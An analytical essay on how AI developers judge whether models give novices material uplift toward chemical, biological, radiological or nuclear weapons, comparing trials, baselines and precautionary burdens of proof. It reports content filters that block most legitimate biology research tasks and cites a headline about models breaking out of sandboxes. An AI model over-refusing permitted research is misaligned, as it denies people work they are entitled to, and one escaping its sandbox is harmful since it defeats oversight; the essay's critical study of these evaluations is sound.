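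Four of 77 participants with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not significant (P = 0.759). It came closest to significance in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without them (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded at that task with the models and 62.5% without them, a significant difference (P = 0.025).

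So few people finished the core tasks that the main comparison could reliably detect only a very large effect. By a standard formula, a trial of this size has a good chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to a little over 20%, but would miss a rise of 10 percentage points about half the time. To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks afterwards and estimated that the models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). This is the modest speed-up that thezvi was not very worried about, although it measures success rather than speed.

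Participants with the models also got further before failing. They were more likely than the comparison group to reach each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often recommended the wrong materials, and participants with the models placed their first orders sooner without being more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

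The trial is the best public evidence on how well novices can do hands-on work, but the models it tested are now well over a year old. A model that recommended the right materials more reliably would remove one of the main obstacles participants faced.

### How Amazon's study defines material uplift

Gupta and colleagues call their method the Threshold Exceedance Criteria. Before the trial, evaluators have to define who counts as a non-expert, what an attack plan must cover, and how much better a plan must be before the difference counts. In biology, for example, a non-expert needed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but could not have finished a degree in the field. Experience in the field also counted towards the upper limit on expertise.

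Their study had 527 participants across all four CBRN areas. Each received a fictional attacker with a fixed target and a limited budget, and wrote a plan. The researchers divided participants into three groups:

- A crossover group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second.
- A control group planned without the model and then stopped.
- A treatment group planned with the model from the start.

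This design produces two measures. *Generative uplift* compares plans written from scratch with the model to all the first-day plans written without it. *Revisionist uplift* compares the crossover group's plans before and after the model's help. Each plan's score was based on four to six ratings from specialists who did not know whether the author had used the model.

For the revisionist measure, nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement could come from having another day to think. Gupta and colleagues mostly deal with this problem by counting uplift as material only if it passes their test on both measures. That requirement also makes a finding of uplift harder to reach, as does their statistical correction for multiple comparisons.

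Only the radiological plans met the test for material uplift, and the biological plans improved the least. Yet specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of biological plans, 26% of nuclear plans, 68% of radiological plans and 69% of chemical plans, all above the study's 10% cut-off for that criterion. A model can therefore give expert-level instruction without measurably improving what people produce.

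Amazon responded by training the model against the radiological uses the study identified and updating its content filters. On a retest, the model no longer met the criteria. No one carried out the plans, so the specialists' estimates of whether they would succeed are still guesses.

### Trial groups and written baselines

| Trial | Baseline in the company's framework at the time | What the comparison group had |
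|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Existing resources, such as textbooks and search engines | The internet of the day |
| Anthropic, Opus 4, 2025 | 2023-level online resources, for up to a year | The internet of 2025, for up to two days |
| Hong and colleagues, summer 2025 | Not tied to a company's framework | The internet of 2025, with language models blocked |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Publicly available research or tools | A traditional search engine |

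None of these trials recreated the conditions of a past year, and none set out to give the comparison group a rival's chatbot. In practice, researchers keep choosing a present-day baseline without AI, which is the easiest to arrange. Google wrote the same baseline into its framework in September 2025. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute had compared several developers, including Google, and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

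Hong and colleagues' result does not by itself show that a model fell short of OpenAI's High threshold, because the model's advantage over the tools of 2021 could be larger than the one they measured.

### OpenAI's first High classification

OpenAI had no comparison group when it classified ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025. It wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was taking a precautionary approach. OpenAI chose the classification, then, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

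OpenAI's evidence came from test questions and expert opinion. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, although all the models beat the average human score of 40%. It was better than earlier models at finding errors in laboratory procedures, but worse than the median of 19 PhD scientists. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier o3 model.

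OpenAI also asked seven specialists to work with the model for three to five hours each. They thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also thought that less experienced users would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. On this evidence, the model would help people with laboratory experience more than the novices described in the High threshold.

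The tests compared the model with human experts or older models, and the specialists compared it with whatever models and resources they knew. Nobody compared a novice using the model with a novice using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may have considered that comparison when it weighed the results, but it did not report an estimate.

OpenAI noticed the problem with judging each model against the one before. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that recent gains might each look minor but could together push a model over the threshold. It treated the comparison with earlier models as a reason to act, though a less careful company could have used the same small difference to justify doing nothing.

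OpenAI gave the same precautionary reason for treating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. The precautionary basis for these classifications is easy to miss. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent's High classification meant the model could provide meaningful assistance to novices, which OpenAI had said it could not establish.

### Google's finding for Gemini 3 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro fell short of the company's CBRN level, and kept the safeguards only as an extra precaution. The early warning for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had meant that the model might be getting close to that level, not that Google had measured enough uplift to reach it.

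External testers compared Gemini 3 Pro's answers with open sources, which fits Google's AI-free baseline fairly well. But outsiders can't check how large the difference was. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complained that Google repeatedly described a test, said it had learned a lot and then withheld the results. Anthropic did the same in several places in its much longer report.

### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

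In April 2026 Anthropic reported another controlled trial, this time on virology. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an average score of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for people who used the model as an agent. The second score is about two and a half times the first, as in the Opus 4 trial, but the match means little because the tasks were different. Work done with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Opus 4.6.

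Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported a much closer decision on novel weapons. Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but judged that it did not cross the higher threshold. The substitution test had replaced the old wording only two weeks earlier. Mythos 5 may well have met the old wording's looser requirement for capability, but it is harder to judge whether it met the stricter requirement for harm.

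Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model released that June, did not raise such doubts. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that it gave limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability.

By September, Anthropic was routinely treating its strongest models as past the lower threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold, and that the company had "conservatively" treated weaker models as having passed it. The model scored high on automated tests, including 0.58 on a virology test where experts average 0.22. Anthropic concluded only that the model "may" cross the lower threshold, and named no baseline for that judgment.

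Anthropic did find that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher threshold. It asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing useful beyond "textbooks/simple web search" and 4 meant insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The bottom of the scale is very close to the baseline in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Biologists gave a median score of 2. Of three chemists, two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. With so few raters, it is hard to get a reliable average from scores that differ this much.

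Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise that came closer to testing substitution. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

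This was arguably a harder test than Anthropic's policy calls for, because the specialists also had the new model, not just the AI of 2023. The generalists still nearly matched them. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in this scenario, but it based its verdict on other weaknesses, including poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Five teams working on one agricultural problem is too little evidence to settle the question either way.

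No team worked without the model, so the counterfactual was based on the participants' opinions. Seven of the nine who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again assumed that the model had passed the lower threshold and found that it had not passed the higher one. Its main reason was that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Comparing a model with its predecessor is reasonable when the same weaknesses remain, but it becomes riskier if each weakness shrinks a little with every release.

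Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, with the same verdict on novel weapons. According to passages thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In two exercises with 16 participants each, 13 in one and 14 in the other thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

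"Without Claude Mythos 5.2" is an unclear baseline. A participant might imagine working with a search engine, Opus 5.5 or a rival's chatbot, and would probably give a different answer in each case. The estimates show that people found the model very useful, but not what they compared it with.

### What precaution does to the baseline

When a company has to show that a model falls short, uncertainty about the baseline counts against the model. Suppose evaluators can place success with the model only between *p*-low and *p*-high, and success with the baseline only between *b*-low and *b*-high. As before, *t* is the smallest difference that counts. The two possible burdens of proof give different rules:

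**Company must show the model falls short: safeguards apply unless p-high − b-low < t**

**Evaluators must show uplift: safeguards apply only if p-low − b-high ≥ t**

In a hypothetical case, the success rate is between 14% and 18% with the model and between 2% and 9% with the baseline, and the required difference is 10 percentage points. The first rule uses 18 minus 2, or 16 points, so the safeguards apply. The second uses 14 minus 9, or 5 points, so they don't.

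Now suppose evaluators learn that the baseline is exactly 9%. The largest possible difference falls to 9 points, so the safeguards no longer apply under either rule, even though the model is just as capable as before. The safeguards had applied because evaluators were unsure of the baseline.

So a precautionary rule in effect uses the lowest plausible baseline, which makes a hard-to-measure baseline like the tools of 2021 stricter than it looks. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 followed the first rule. OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent came close to it, although its framework doesn't require the company to prove that a model falls short. Amazon's study is much closer to the second rule, because Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant improvement before they would describe uplift as material.

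Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate shows that the burden of proof can determine whether real data lead to safeguards. Suppose a threshold required a model to double a novice's chance of success. Their interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes a doubling, so safeguards would be required if the company had to rule one out, but not if someone had to demonstrate one.

Applying safeguards as a precaution also weakens the reason to measure uplift, because a trial can't trigger safeguards that are already in place. Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant protections already exist. It may also skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. This saves effort but leaves the company with less evidence if it later wants to argue that the protections are unnecessary.

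### Too cautious, or measuring the wrong thing?

Hong and colleagues' trial gives some support to the complaint that precaution triggers safeguards too readily. The trial was under way when OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High, and it found no significant increase in novices' completion of the core tasks. The filters also hinder legitimate researchers. Fable is the publicly available version of each Mythos model, with stricter filters. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported a further cut of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, although Fable still blocks most biology research tasks.

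False positives are partly the fault of the filter rather than the threshold. A company can decide early that a model needs safeguards and still build filters that don't block vaccine researchers. Anthropic has tried to do this by narrowing its filters and giving vetted organisations access to Mythos.

Early safeguards are also easier to reverse than a release that turns out to be dangerous, especially if someone has copied the model's weights. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. That seems right for a first decision, but uncertainty is a weaker reason to keep the same safeguards for years without trying to reduce it.

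The other complaint is that benchmark scores have replaced the counterfactual test. Models already beat experts on biology benchmarks, but Hong and colleagues found that novices got only a modest benefit from the models in the laboratory. Amazon similarly found expert-level instruction in all four areas but material uplift in only one. High scores alone are therefore poor evidence of uplift, though low scores may be better evidence that a model falls short, provided the evaluators elicited its best performance.

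Companies have a practical reason to rely on benchmarks, because laboratory trials can take much longer than the time between model releases. Hong and colleagues' participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and the results came out six months after they finished. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. A company that waited for a laboratory trial of every model would release far fewer models, which some critics would welcome. A more modest option is to run a large trial once or twice a year and use it to check how benchmark scores relate to what people can do with a model's help.

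Thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but objected that Anthropic had not said how high the graders' estimate would have to be to change its conclusion. The estimate had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5, from 8.4 working days to 15, and the conclusion stayed the same. Without a number fixed in advance, nobody outside the company can tell whether 30 days would change it.
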